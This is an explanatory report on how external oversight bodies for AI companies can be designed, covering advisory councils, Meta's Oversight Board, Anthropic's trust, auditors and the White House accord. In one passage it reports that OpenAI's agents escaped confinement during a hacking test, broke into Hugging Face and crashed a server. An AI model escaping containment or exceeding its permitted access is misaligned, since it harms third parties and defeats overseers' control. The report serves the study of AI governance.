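# Designing external oversight of AI companies: membership, meetings, published recommendations and company replies

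## What an external oversight body for an AI company is

An external oversight body is a standing group that reviews a company's AI work and gives advice or decisions on it. Most of its members do not work for the company. Companies have convened such groups since at least 2016, on subjects including health software, police equipment, social media posts and chatbots. The body's written rules, called a charter, normally set its remit, powers, membership, funding and procedures. The company usually plays a large part in writing the charter, so two bodies with similar names can have very different powers.

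An external oversight body can issue recommendations, which the company is free to decline, or binding decisions, which the company has committed in advance to carry out. Most external bodies make only recommendations.

Some definitions are narrower. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a short guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a board of experts who audit AI systems for compliance with laws, regulations and established standards. This definition fits an auditor well but is less suited to the questions companies often bring to outside advisers, such as how a chatbot should answer a distressed fifteen-year-old, because there may be no settled standard for them.

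### Five forms of external oversight

External oversight takes five forms, which differ in who creates the body and in what it can make the company do.

An advisory council can only advise, so the company may ignore it. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which announced a group of researchers who advise the company on ChatGPT and mental health, includes the sentence "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A company can set up a council like this in weeks, and it gives up no authority by doing so. Three older bodies also belong here:

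- Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which the company announced in 2019 to advise it on the ethics of AI;
- the AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board of Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces;
- the outside reviewers of DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who first met in June 2016 and planned four meetings a year and an annual statement, according to the law firm CMS in *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018).

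A board with some binding powers can overrule the company on a defined class of questions and only advise it on the rest. Meta's Oversight Board is the main example. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta must carry out its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts unless doing so could break the law. The board's proposals for changing Meta's policies are only recommendations. Even so, the board has made more recommendations than decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both board members, report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations.

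One kind of external oversight body is a trust that appoints company directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic reports that their appointees now make up a majority of its board. The company does not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. They influence products only through the directors they choose, so although the trust has substantial formal power, it is hard for outsiders to observe its influence.

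An external auditor is an outside firm or institute that a company hires to test whether its controls work and its statements are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks for auditors, which are to verify particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and to evaluate the company's systems and practices against standards. Both tasks need "deep, secure access to non-public information", which can include the inside of the model, governance records and interviews with staff. At the start of 2026, according to the paper, most assessments relied on public information and public products, and a developer that gave assessors more access could largely shape the timing, scope and publication of their work. Six large companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White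 House, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor measures the company against a standard and reports the result, while a council can argue that the standard is wrong.

A company cannot dissolve an oversight body set up by law when its advice becomes awkward. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, provides for an advisory forum of stakeholders and a scientific panel of independent experts, both of which advise public authorities rather than companies. The drawback is that legislation is slow. Yoshino and Lemos regard it as necessary but argue that the lag is structural, because companies have moved on to the next generation of technology by the time lawmakers have dealt with the last.

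### Safety teams and directors' committees

AI companies also review their own work, and some internal reviewers have more power than any external body. Employees on an internal safety team test models and design safeguards. They see more than outsiders do, and they see it earlier. But the managers who want the product released also set the team's budget and decide its members' careers. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

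A committee of the company's own directors stands above management and can give it orders. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of new AI systems it finds unsafe. This committee is hard to classify because it formally belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its powers form part of an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance.

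That is a better record than most advisory councils have, but the committee is not external. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company, found that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company under review. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The foundation has since appointed another director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

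### The case for outside review

In the document that explains its trust, Anthropic sets out the usual argument for bringing in outsiders. Managers answer to directors. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and alone have the right to sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. All of this pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves through the terms they negotiate, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm. The greater the possible harm to people without a contract, the worse this arrangement serves them.

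Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors may weigh the public good against returns to stockholders. This eases the pressure to put stockholders first, but Anthropic concedes that it does not make directors accountable to the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

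Even a manager who didn't care about money would have trouble judging a system they had spent a year building. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that assess their own systems as "grading their own homework", and they also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their confinement during a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The episode shows that insiders can misjudge a risk they have already noticed, but not that outsiders would have judged it better, since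 nobody outside the company was monitoring the test.

The evidence for outside testing before release is more direct. Brundage and colleagues report that two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Several coauthors work at organizations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the conclusion. The finding also concerns skilled testers with early access to the model, so it lends little support to a panel of experts who meet a few times a year and see slides.

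External reviewers also have weaknesses. CSIRO warns that they may have conflicts of interest and that qualified people are in short supply. CMS warned in 2018 that once an ethics board exists, everyone else in the company may treat ethics as the board's job. A body that depends on the company for funding, appointments and information also remains under some of the pressures it was meant to escape. The argument from incentives therefore favors outside review only to the extent that managers do not control those three things.

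### From disclosure to checking

For advice from outside to change a product, six things have to happen in order:

1. The company discloses what it is building and what it knows about the risks. It does so on a schedule, or when a trigger occurs: an event, such as a planned model release or a serious incident, that obliges it to consult the body outside regular meetings.
2. The body meets and consults stakeholders, the people and groups whom the company's AI affects. They include users, workers, communities and people who never chose to use it.
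3. The body recommends a change.
4. The body or the company publishes the recommendation, with redaction where necessary, which means removing passages to protect secrets, security or privacy.
5. The company replies in writing that it accepts or declines, and why.
6. Someone checks the implementation, that is, whether the company has done what it accepted and not merely promised to.

An invented case shows how much each step depends on the others. A company plans a chatbot feature for users aged 13 to 17. The chatbot will remember what they confide in it and message them first if they have been silent for a day. In a trial, the heaviest users doubled the time they spent chatting after midnight. The company has an advisory council, and a sensible outcome would be a chatbot that sends no messages at night.

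If the company shows the council its launch plan but not the trial results, the members have no reason to ask whether the chatbot writes to teenagers at two in the morning. They spend the meeting on the privacy notice and publish sound advice about it. The company promptly accepts the advice, and an auditor later confirms that the notice has changed. Five steps have gone well, but the chatbot still writes to teenagers at night.

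Full disclosure does not help if the council next meets six weeks after the launch, when the company has already advertised the feature to parents and would find it expensive to withdraw. A timely meeting also does not help much if nobody talks to teenagers. The members might settle on a switch that only a parent can turn on, unaware that teenagers would open a second account with a false date of birth.

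A recommendation has to be specific for the company to be able to accept or refuse it. "The chatbot should send no messages between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. to users under 18" is specific enough, while "The company should take care over night-time use" is too vague. But if the recommendation reaches only the head of product, in a private letter, he or she can ignore it without consequence, because no parent, reporter or regulator knows to ask about it. Publication lets them ask, but the company can still answer that it values the council's input and is always working to improve. Nobody can tell from this whether it has agreed to anything, and a person sent to check would have no promise to check against.

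Finally, suppose the company accepts the quiet hours in writing and announces them, but its engineers build them into the phone app and not the website. The public record would show the recommendation as accepted and carried out. To discover that the website was left out, someone outside the company would have to open a test account there registered to a fifteen-year-old, leave it idle for a day and check whether anything arrives after midnight.

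## What the main proposals ask for

Researchers, members of Meta's Oversight Board, professional evaluators and the White House have all published terms for reviewing AI companies. Some proposals offer a company options, and others set minimum conditions. They differ most on whether the company should have to obey the reviewers.

### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier give the fullest account of the options in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023; journal version 2024). They divide the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. Their "ethics board" can be internal or external. They write for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, and they judge each option by how well it would protect large groups of people from accidents and misuse, including unlikely but severe disasters.

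A board could take on one or more of six responsibilities:

- advising the company's directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships and new investors;
- overseeing the release of models and the publication of research that others could misuse;
- helping to assess risks, for example by commissioning an outside audit or trying to get past a model's safety filter;
- reviewing how well the company manages risk in general;
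- interpreting the company's ethics principles, either in the abstract or in a particular case;
- acting as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Schuett and colleagues consider a model's release one of the most important moments for a board to intervene. They also see a danger in involving the board in risk assessment. As CMS warned about ethics in general, the company's own teams may leave the work to the board, and a part-time board may only have time for a quick check. Advice to directors reduces risk only if they take the risk seriously and have the expertise to act on the advice.

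The main choice of legal structure is between a board inside the company and a separate legal entity under contract with it. The contract can require the company to carry out the board's decisions. A separate board could also build up expertise by serving several companies. But Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement, because it would limit their own power. An internal board has much the same strengths and weaknesses as an internal safety team, and management can disband it.

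Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the board's first members, since a bad initial choice can destroy the board. After that, the board would be more independent if it appointed new members itself. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and the company should not be able to remove members for what they decide. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and the members should adequately represent historically marginalized communities. Full-time members would understand the company better, but qualified people with other jobs are unlikely to accept a full-time post.

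Voting rules can determine whether a proposal passes. On a board of ten, a proposal needs six votes if the charter requires a majority of all members, but only four if it requires a majority of those present and seven attend. A high threshold favors inaction because it makes any proposal harder to adopt. The board can meet at fixed intervals, from weekly to annually, in response to events, or both. The charter could list the events that require a meeting, such as the planned deployment of a new model. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if only the company can call an extra meeting. The charter must also specify which decisions the board documents, in how much detail, and who may read the records.

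These judgments are based on argument and the experience of a few boards. They make a good checklist for someone drafting a charter, but they are weak evidence that any particular option works.

### Proposals from members of Meta's Oversight Board

Members of Meta's Oversight Board wrote several of the more recent proposals. They know from experience how a company behaves under review, but they also have an interest in their own board's reputation. Most of them recommend the board as a model while admitting its faults.

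Yoshino and Lemos published their proposal in July 2026, a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both legislation and self-governance by the industry. They ask companies to consider independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company is living up to its stated values. At a minimum, such a body should have:

- funding that the company cannot revoke;
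- members with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- global representation;
- published decisions that include the reasons;
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act;
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advisory recommendations, with a public response from the company to both.

Staggered terms end on different dates, so nobody can replace the whole membership at once. Together with the rules on removal and funding, these terms prevent the company from punishing the oversight body for a decision the company dislikes. Yoshino and Lemos add that the body should control its own membership.

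They also want the body to judge the company against standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Meta's board uses international human rights law, which many countries have accepted. A company could instead bind itself in advance to its own rules, such as a charter or a constitution for its AI model. The choice matters more for an AI company than for a social network. Human rights law offers substantial guidance on whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss an election, but much less on how skilled at hacking a model may be before the company should withhold it. To judge hacking ability, a body would need technical thresholds from another source.

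Yoshino and Lemos apply their tests to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They call the trust innovative, but they object that Anthropic has not published the agreement behind it, that each trustee's term lasts just one year, and that shareholders can overrule the trust. By their standard, the trust falls short on transparency and independence even though it can appoint most of the company's directors.

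A founding member of the Oversight Board calls for several layers of accountability in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a March 2026 essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The layers would be oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users, all independent of both companies and governments.

The essay argues against relying on companies and cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The author also distrusts governments and cites Gabon, where the authorities suspended Facebook and TikTok for reasons that included false information and cyberbullying. Neither example shows that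 an independent body would have done better, but the Anthropic case shows why a promise offers limited protection when the company can withdraw it by itself.

The essay ends with seven requests to technology companies. They should set up an external body with binding authority that chooses its own members from open, documented nominations. The body should have the mandate and resources to issue guidance on emerging risks, because hearing cases only after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. Its members should include engineers, behavioral scientists, public health specialists and people harmed by online platforms, alongside the lawyers, academics and journalists. More than one company should fund it, perhaps through an industry-wide fund.

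The last two requests concern what happens after a decision. The body's decisions and the record of their implementation should be public, in plain language and in several languages. Companies should also treat the findings as material information (information that investors need) and include them in what they tell shareholders and advertisers. The author suggests that Meta's Oversight Board should present its annual report directly to Meta's directors in time for shareholders to see it before their annual meeting. People who contributed to a recommendation should hear whether the company carried it out and, if not, where it stalled.

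The author cites a study of 52 listed US companies to show that investors would care. Companies with formal accountability structures for risks to society had less volatile share prices. This is only a correlation, and companies that were already stable may be more likely to set up such structures.

Suzanne Nossel, another member of the board, is more concerned with what individual users can do. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience at the board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. An earlier Nossel essay, *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, criticized the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behavior it wants from its model Claude, because it gives users no rights if Claude behaves badly. Nossel wants users to have clear rules, an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and a way to contest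 harmful answers, unexplained refusals and patterns of error. For example, if Claude declines to answer a political question, it should be able to explain why and say whether a less restrictive response was possible.

Nossel also recommends an independent body that would publish reasoned decisions and give stakeholders and civil society a way to be heard. It could not review every complaint, because a popular chatbot may refuse as many requests in a few minutes as Meta's board has issued decisions since it was founded. The body would have to choose cases that represent many others, and the company would need its own appeals system for the rest.

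*What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) also lists conditions for consulting experts: broad representation, substantial funding, transparent data sharing, safeguards for independence, and a determination to take advice seriously even when it costs money. Carozza and Nossel faulted OpenAI's well-being council for drawing all but one of its members from North America, although the company's products are available in more than 150 countries.

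*Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter from the Oversight Board to the people building AI, dated October 1, 2026. According to Sina Finance (2026), a Chinese financial news service, the board holds that any oversight body must have a diverse membership, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The last condition is awkward for the board because Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it.

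### Standards for auditors and evaluators

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI Audit Standards Board whose main job would be to write and maintain standards for audits, much as similar bodies do in financial accounting. The paper distinguishes these audit standards, which set out how an auditor should examine a system, from AI standards, which set out what a system or its developer must do.

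Manheim and colleagues argue for a permanent board mainly because a written standard goes out of date quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a stronger underlying model and then gained the ability to interpret and create images, so an audit designed for the first version would have missed much of what the later ones could do. The technology around a model changes too. A programming model that is no help to a bioterrorist today may become dangerous when better biological design software appears. In early 2023, outside developers released AutoGPT, a program that used a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues point out that no internal audit of the model had tested for this, because nobody was yet using it that way.

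A developer can also prepare for a fixed test. If the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score shows little about the model's abilities. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

They draw three conclusions. Auditors should examine how a company builds its systems as well as the finished product, because tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the final model. The industry needs a stronger safety culture. Airlines and nuclear operators already assess theirs, partly by asking employees how seriously their workplace takes safety. And auditors need the power to use their judgment, which a standard procedure would take away.

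Manheim and colleagues look to other industries for the details. Financial auditors get comprehensive access to a company's internal records and keep them confidential. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug manufacturers regularly and makes the results public. Manheim and colleagues also want developers, auditors, governments and the public to stay involved while the standards develop, rather than be consulted only once. Because the standards can change, a company may not know which one will apply by the time its model is ready, and outsiders will find it harder to compare one year's audit with the next.

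*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organizations that test AI systems. It followed calls from AI companies to embed outside evaluators, which means letting them work inside the company. The signatories want every frontier developer to do this, and they want the evaluators to examine serious incidents and the company's training and safety practices as well as its models.

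An evaluator counts as independent under the letter only if it has full editorial control over its findings. A frontier developer must not own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. These organizations should also be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms of their work. Evaluators are among the signatories and would gain work if companies followed the letter, but some would also lose contracts under the ban on other significant business.

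### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

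1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They apply during training and deployment and cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
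3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Only the third layer brings in an outside organization. The fourth, like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is not external.

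The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text allows for the measures to become law later. For now, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Manheim and colleagues had warned against this arrangement a year earlier, arguing that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

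The accord itself set no dates. On December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published the following deadlines, as Stan reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

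A company can therefore meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the January committee meeting is only an aim. Companies have to announce their roadmaps, but neither the four layers nor the deadlines require anyone to publish what the auditors find. They also give no role to users, workers or other outside stakeholders, so a chatbot that writes to teenagers at night could pass through all four layers without anyone talking to a teenager.

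### Agreement and disagreement

The table compares the terms of six proposals. "Silent" means that the proposal does not address the point.

| Proposal | How often to meet | Whom to include | What to publish | How the company must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | At fixed intervals, when events require it, or both | Technical, ethical and legal experts, with marginalized communities represented | The charter settles what to document and who may read it | As the contract provides; decisions can be binding or advisory |
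| Yoshino and Lemos | Silent | Members from many regions and cultures | Decisions, the reasons for them and how the body reached them | Publicly, to both binding decisions and recommendations |
| Just Security | Silent on intervals; wants guidance before harm spreads | Many professions, and people who have experienced harm | Decisions and their implementation, in plain language | By carrying out binding decisions; silent on written replies |
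| Nossel | Silent | Diverse experts, with a channel for stakeholders | Decisions and the reasons for them | By explaining decisions to affected users; silent on replies to the body |
| Manheim and colleagues | Continuing work, to keep standards current | Developers, auditors, governments and the public | Audit results, as with drug inspections | By opening its development process to auditors |
| White House accord | Companies meet regularly on standards; directors' committees aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | An external auditor; silent on other outsiders | A roadmap for safety controls; silent on audit findings | By fixing the problems found; silent on public replies |

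Some form of independent review has wide support. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters published between July and October 2026, including the one from the AI Evaluator Forum, and found that all four treat independent oversight as essential. The signatories include 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and, on a separate letter, 84 academics, technical experts and civil society organizations, most of them from outside North America and Europe. But relatively few people signed more than one letter, and the letters have different priorities, which Pielemeier reads as a lack of coordination. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps lead the project behind one of the letters.

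The proposals also call for independent reviewers from more than one profession and more than one country. Yoshino and Lemos, Nossel, and the Just Security essay don't give a meeting schedule or set a deadline for the company's reply. A company could therefore meet most of their requirements and still consult the body only after a launch, or take a year to answer its recommendations.

The proposals differ on whether the oversight body should have binding power. The Just Security essay calls for an external body whose decisions carry real consequences. Yoshino and Lemos want the body to have binding power over some questions and give advice on others. Schuett and colleagues think that a board with binding powers would probably reduce risk more than one without them, and would make the company's commitment more credible, but they expect many companies to oppose it. Under the White House accord,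 the outside auditor reports to the directors, who still decide what happens next.

Schuett and colleagues note that a board cannot physically force a company to comply, even with a binding decision. If the company ignores a ruling, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a company with billions in revenue may prefer to a delayed product. The contract can also allow exceptions, for instance by letting the company's directors override a ruling if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. A board without binding powers can still put pressure on the company by publishing its advice, or its members can resign in protest. Employees or shareholders may then add their own pressure.

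Meta's experience supports binding power only in a narrow area, because obeying a ruling on a single post costs the company almost nothing. A frontier developer that delayed a model for two months could lose a lot of revenue and its lead over competitors. Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the board's policy recommendations in whole or in part. This suggests that public advice can influence a company, but the figure is the board's own count and includes partial adoption, and Meta may have accepted the less demanding recommendations more readily.

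Neither Yoshino and Lemos nor the Just Security essay specifies which of an AI company's decisions should be subject to binding rulings. Schuett and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a board might veto or delay a model's deployment. A charter has to be more exact. For the chatbot that writes to teenagers at night, it would have to state whether the council may only recommend quiet hours or may hold back the feature until the company has built them.

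## Setting the body's powers, funding and access to information

Before it covers members or meetings, a charter has to establish which of the body's decisions bind the company, whether the body may choose its own subjects, who pays for it, and what information it may see. These choices depend on one another. A veto over a product launch is no use if the body learns of the launch only when it becomes public. Full access to test results does not help much if the company can cut the body's budget when the body objects to something.

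Meta's Oversight Board has a long public record on these points. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy, trace the board to a crisis at Facebook (now Meta). Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data on millions of Facebook users, and critics held the company partly responsible for the massacre of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced plans for the board in 2018. Its 20 members check Meta's decisions against both the company's rules for users and human rights law, so they can fault a rule even when Meta has followed it correctly.

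### Advice or binding decisions

Meta has promised to obey the board only on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. Yoshino feared becoming a "heat shield" for Meta and repeatedly asked, while interviewing for the board, whether its decisions were binding. Yoshino now believes the board's recommendations have had more effect than those decisions.

In one case before Meta's Oversight Board, a picture of a curtain with the caption "self-hanging curtains" urged transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's rules already banned such posts, so the binding order to remove it only corrected a mistake. Asking whether Meta trained its moderators to recognize coded messages was more useful. Another case, about a manipulated video of Joe Biden, led the board to press for labels on manipulated media, which Meta now uses as standard.

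The board's binding power mattered more in a case from Cambodia. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence in a long video speech. Meta wanted to leave the video up, which Yoshino concedes was an arguable position, but the board ordered Meta to remove it. Members feared that Hun Sen would expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but Meta complied. Meta therefore kept its promise when it disagreed with the ruling and had something to lose, though this is a single case, told by a participant, and Cambodia is a small market.

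Meta's Oversight Board can rule on individual posts, but Meta can change the rules for those posts without consulting it. Meta did so in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programs and relax rules that protected immigrants and LGBT people. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, he reportedly consulted only a "handful" of people at Meta, and a co-chair of the board called the changes a surprise. A charter that makes rulings binding should therefore also require the company to consult the body before changing the rules on which those rulings are based.

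Few of an AI company's important decisions resemble a dispute over a single post. A question suits a binding decision if it has a yes-or-no answer, the body can see the evidence, and the company can recover from a wrong answer. Holding back a chatbot feature for a month would usually pass these tests. Redesigning the feature would not, because the engineers know far more than the members about what will work, so the body should only recommend design changes. For the chatbot that writes to teenagers at night, the clause might read:

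> The company will give the council the results of every trial of a feature open to users under 18. If the council finds, within 14 days of receiving them, that the feature is likely to cause serious harm, the company will not release it until the council has reviewed a revised version. If the council makes no finding in that time, the company may release the feature.

Under this wording, the company cannot avoid a review by marketing the feature to adults while leaving it open to teenagers. It also gains nothing by withholding the trial results, because the 14 days begin only when the council has them. The last sentence protects the company if the council cannot reach a decision. The clause does not cover what happens if the council also objects to the revised version. A charter could allow two such holds and then leave the decision to the company's directors, who would have to publish their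 reasons.

### Power over the company's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts through the directors it appoints and does not rule on products. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to prepare for a public share sale, confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's special share carries no vote on most other matters and no claim on profits. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the trust can stop company decisions, but Anthropic's own summary mentions no such direct power.

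Trustees who wanted to keep a chatbot silent at night would have to persuade their directors or replace them, which is far too slow for a single feature. Appointment power is better suited to a dispute over the company's whole direction. Anthropic gave an example in 2023, saying the trust can ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that means being second to market.

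The trustees also advise the directors and the company's leaders on critical decisions, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust. Anthropic must notify the trustees in advance of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, giving them time to act through their directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists two such actions: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a change of ownership for most of the shares.

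An oversight body that appoints most of a company's directors can also lose that majority through a vacancy. Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. One of those four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not named a replacement by October 7, according to loops. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Later in October, the trust itself had four trustees for five seats. A charter should set a deadline for filling empty seats and specify who fills them if the deadline passes.

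Yoshino and Lemos objected to the trust's unpublished agreement, its one-year terms and the shareholders' ability to override it. In its 2023 account, Anthropic confirms the one-year terms and says the trustees elect their successors, so a trustee who wants another year does not need the company's approval. This makes the short terms less worrying than if Anthropic's management controlled renewal. But loops points out that the unpublished agreement may contain further rules on how trustees get their seats.

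The override is the more serious weakness. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the figures. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. By October 2026 loops could find no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's consent before its special share can become an ordinary one, and so inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors, was public at the time.

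Anthropic was set to become a publicly traded company in November, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Its October filing provides for new classes of stock, among them a single share that gives the seven co-founders together 50.1 percent of the vote on most stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If so, the chief executive and the president, both founders, belong to the group that can overrule the body set up to check the company's leadership.

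The balance between the founders and the trust may shift over time. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

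The trust also has the side effect of exempting Anthropic from another safeguard. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

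Members who are barred from owning shares may still have other personal interests in the company, such as the prospect of a job there. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his conduct as a trustee, but outsiders cannot check. A charter can avoid this doubt by barring members from company jobs for a year or two after they leave.

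In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer it as a model for others. Anyone who copies it should at least publish the whole agreement, including the exact majority needed to undo it.

### Choosing its own subjects

An oversight body can take its subjects from complaints, from the company or from its own members. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals from users and cases that Meta refers to it. It also gives advisory opinions on broader policies when Meta asks for them. In April 2026, *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, an article in the newsletter Platformer, cited sources who said Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions had slowed in recent months. A company can weaken an oversight body by referring less to it, without breaking any rule.

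The body needs the right to open inquiries itself, because complaints will not reveal every harm. A teenager who enjoys a chatbot's messages at two in the morning has no reason to complain about them, and parents who are asleep will not see them. Other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, may be harmed by a model they have never used and have no account from which to complain.

The body's right to open its own inquiries is of little use unless the company must supply information for them as it does for cases it refers. Companies can reasonably object that members might choose topics because they are in the news, while employees spend months answering questions. A charter can address this by requiring a majority vote and a written question for each inquiry, and by limiting inquiries to perhaps three a year. The limit should not apply after a serious incident, because the company could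 otherwise avoid an inquiry by waiting until the body had used all three.

### Money the company cannot take back

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. Trustees hold the money for the board's use, and Meta cannot take back what it has already paid in. This protects the board from suddenly losing this money over an unwelcome ruling, but Meta can still decide to pay in less next time.

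Meta committed $130 million to the Oversight Board at the start and another $150 million in 2022. In April 2026, Platformer's sources said Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. In May, Meta added $13 million, a tenth of its original commitment. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed the money, which would secure operations through 2028 and go into the irrevocable trust like earlier payments. The announcement is consistent with Platformer's report, since it includes no funding commitment beyond 2028.

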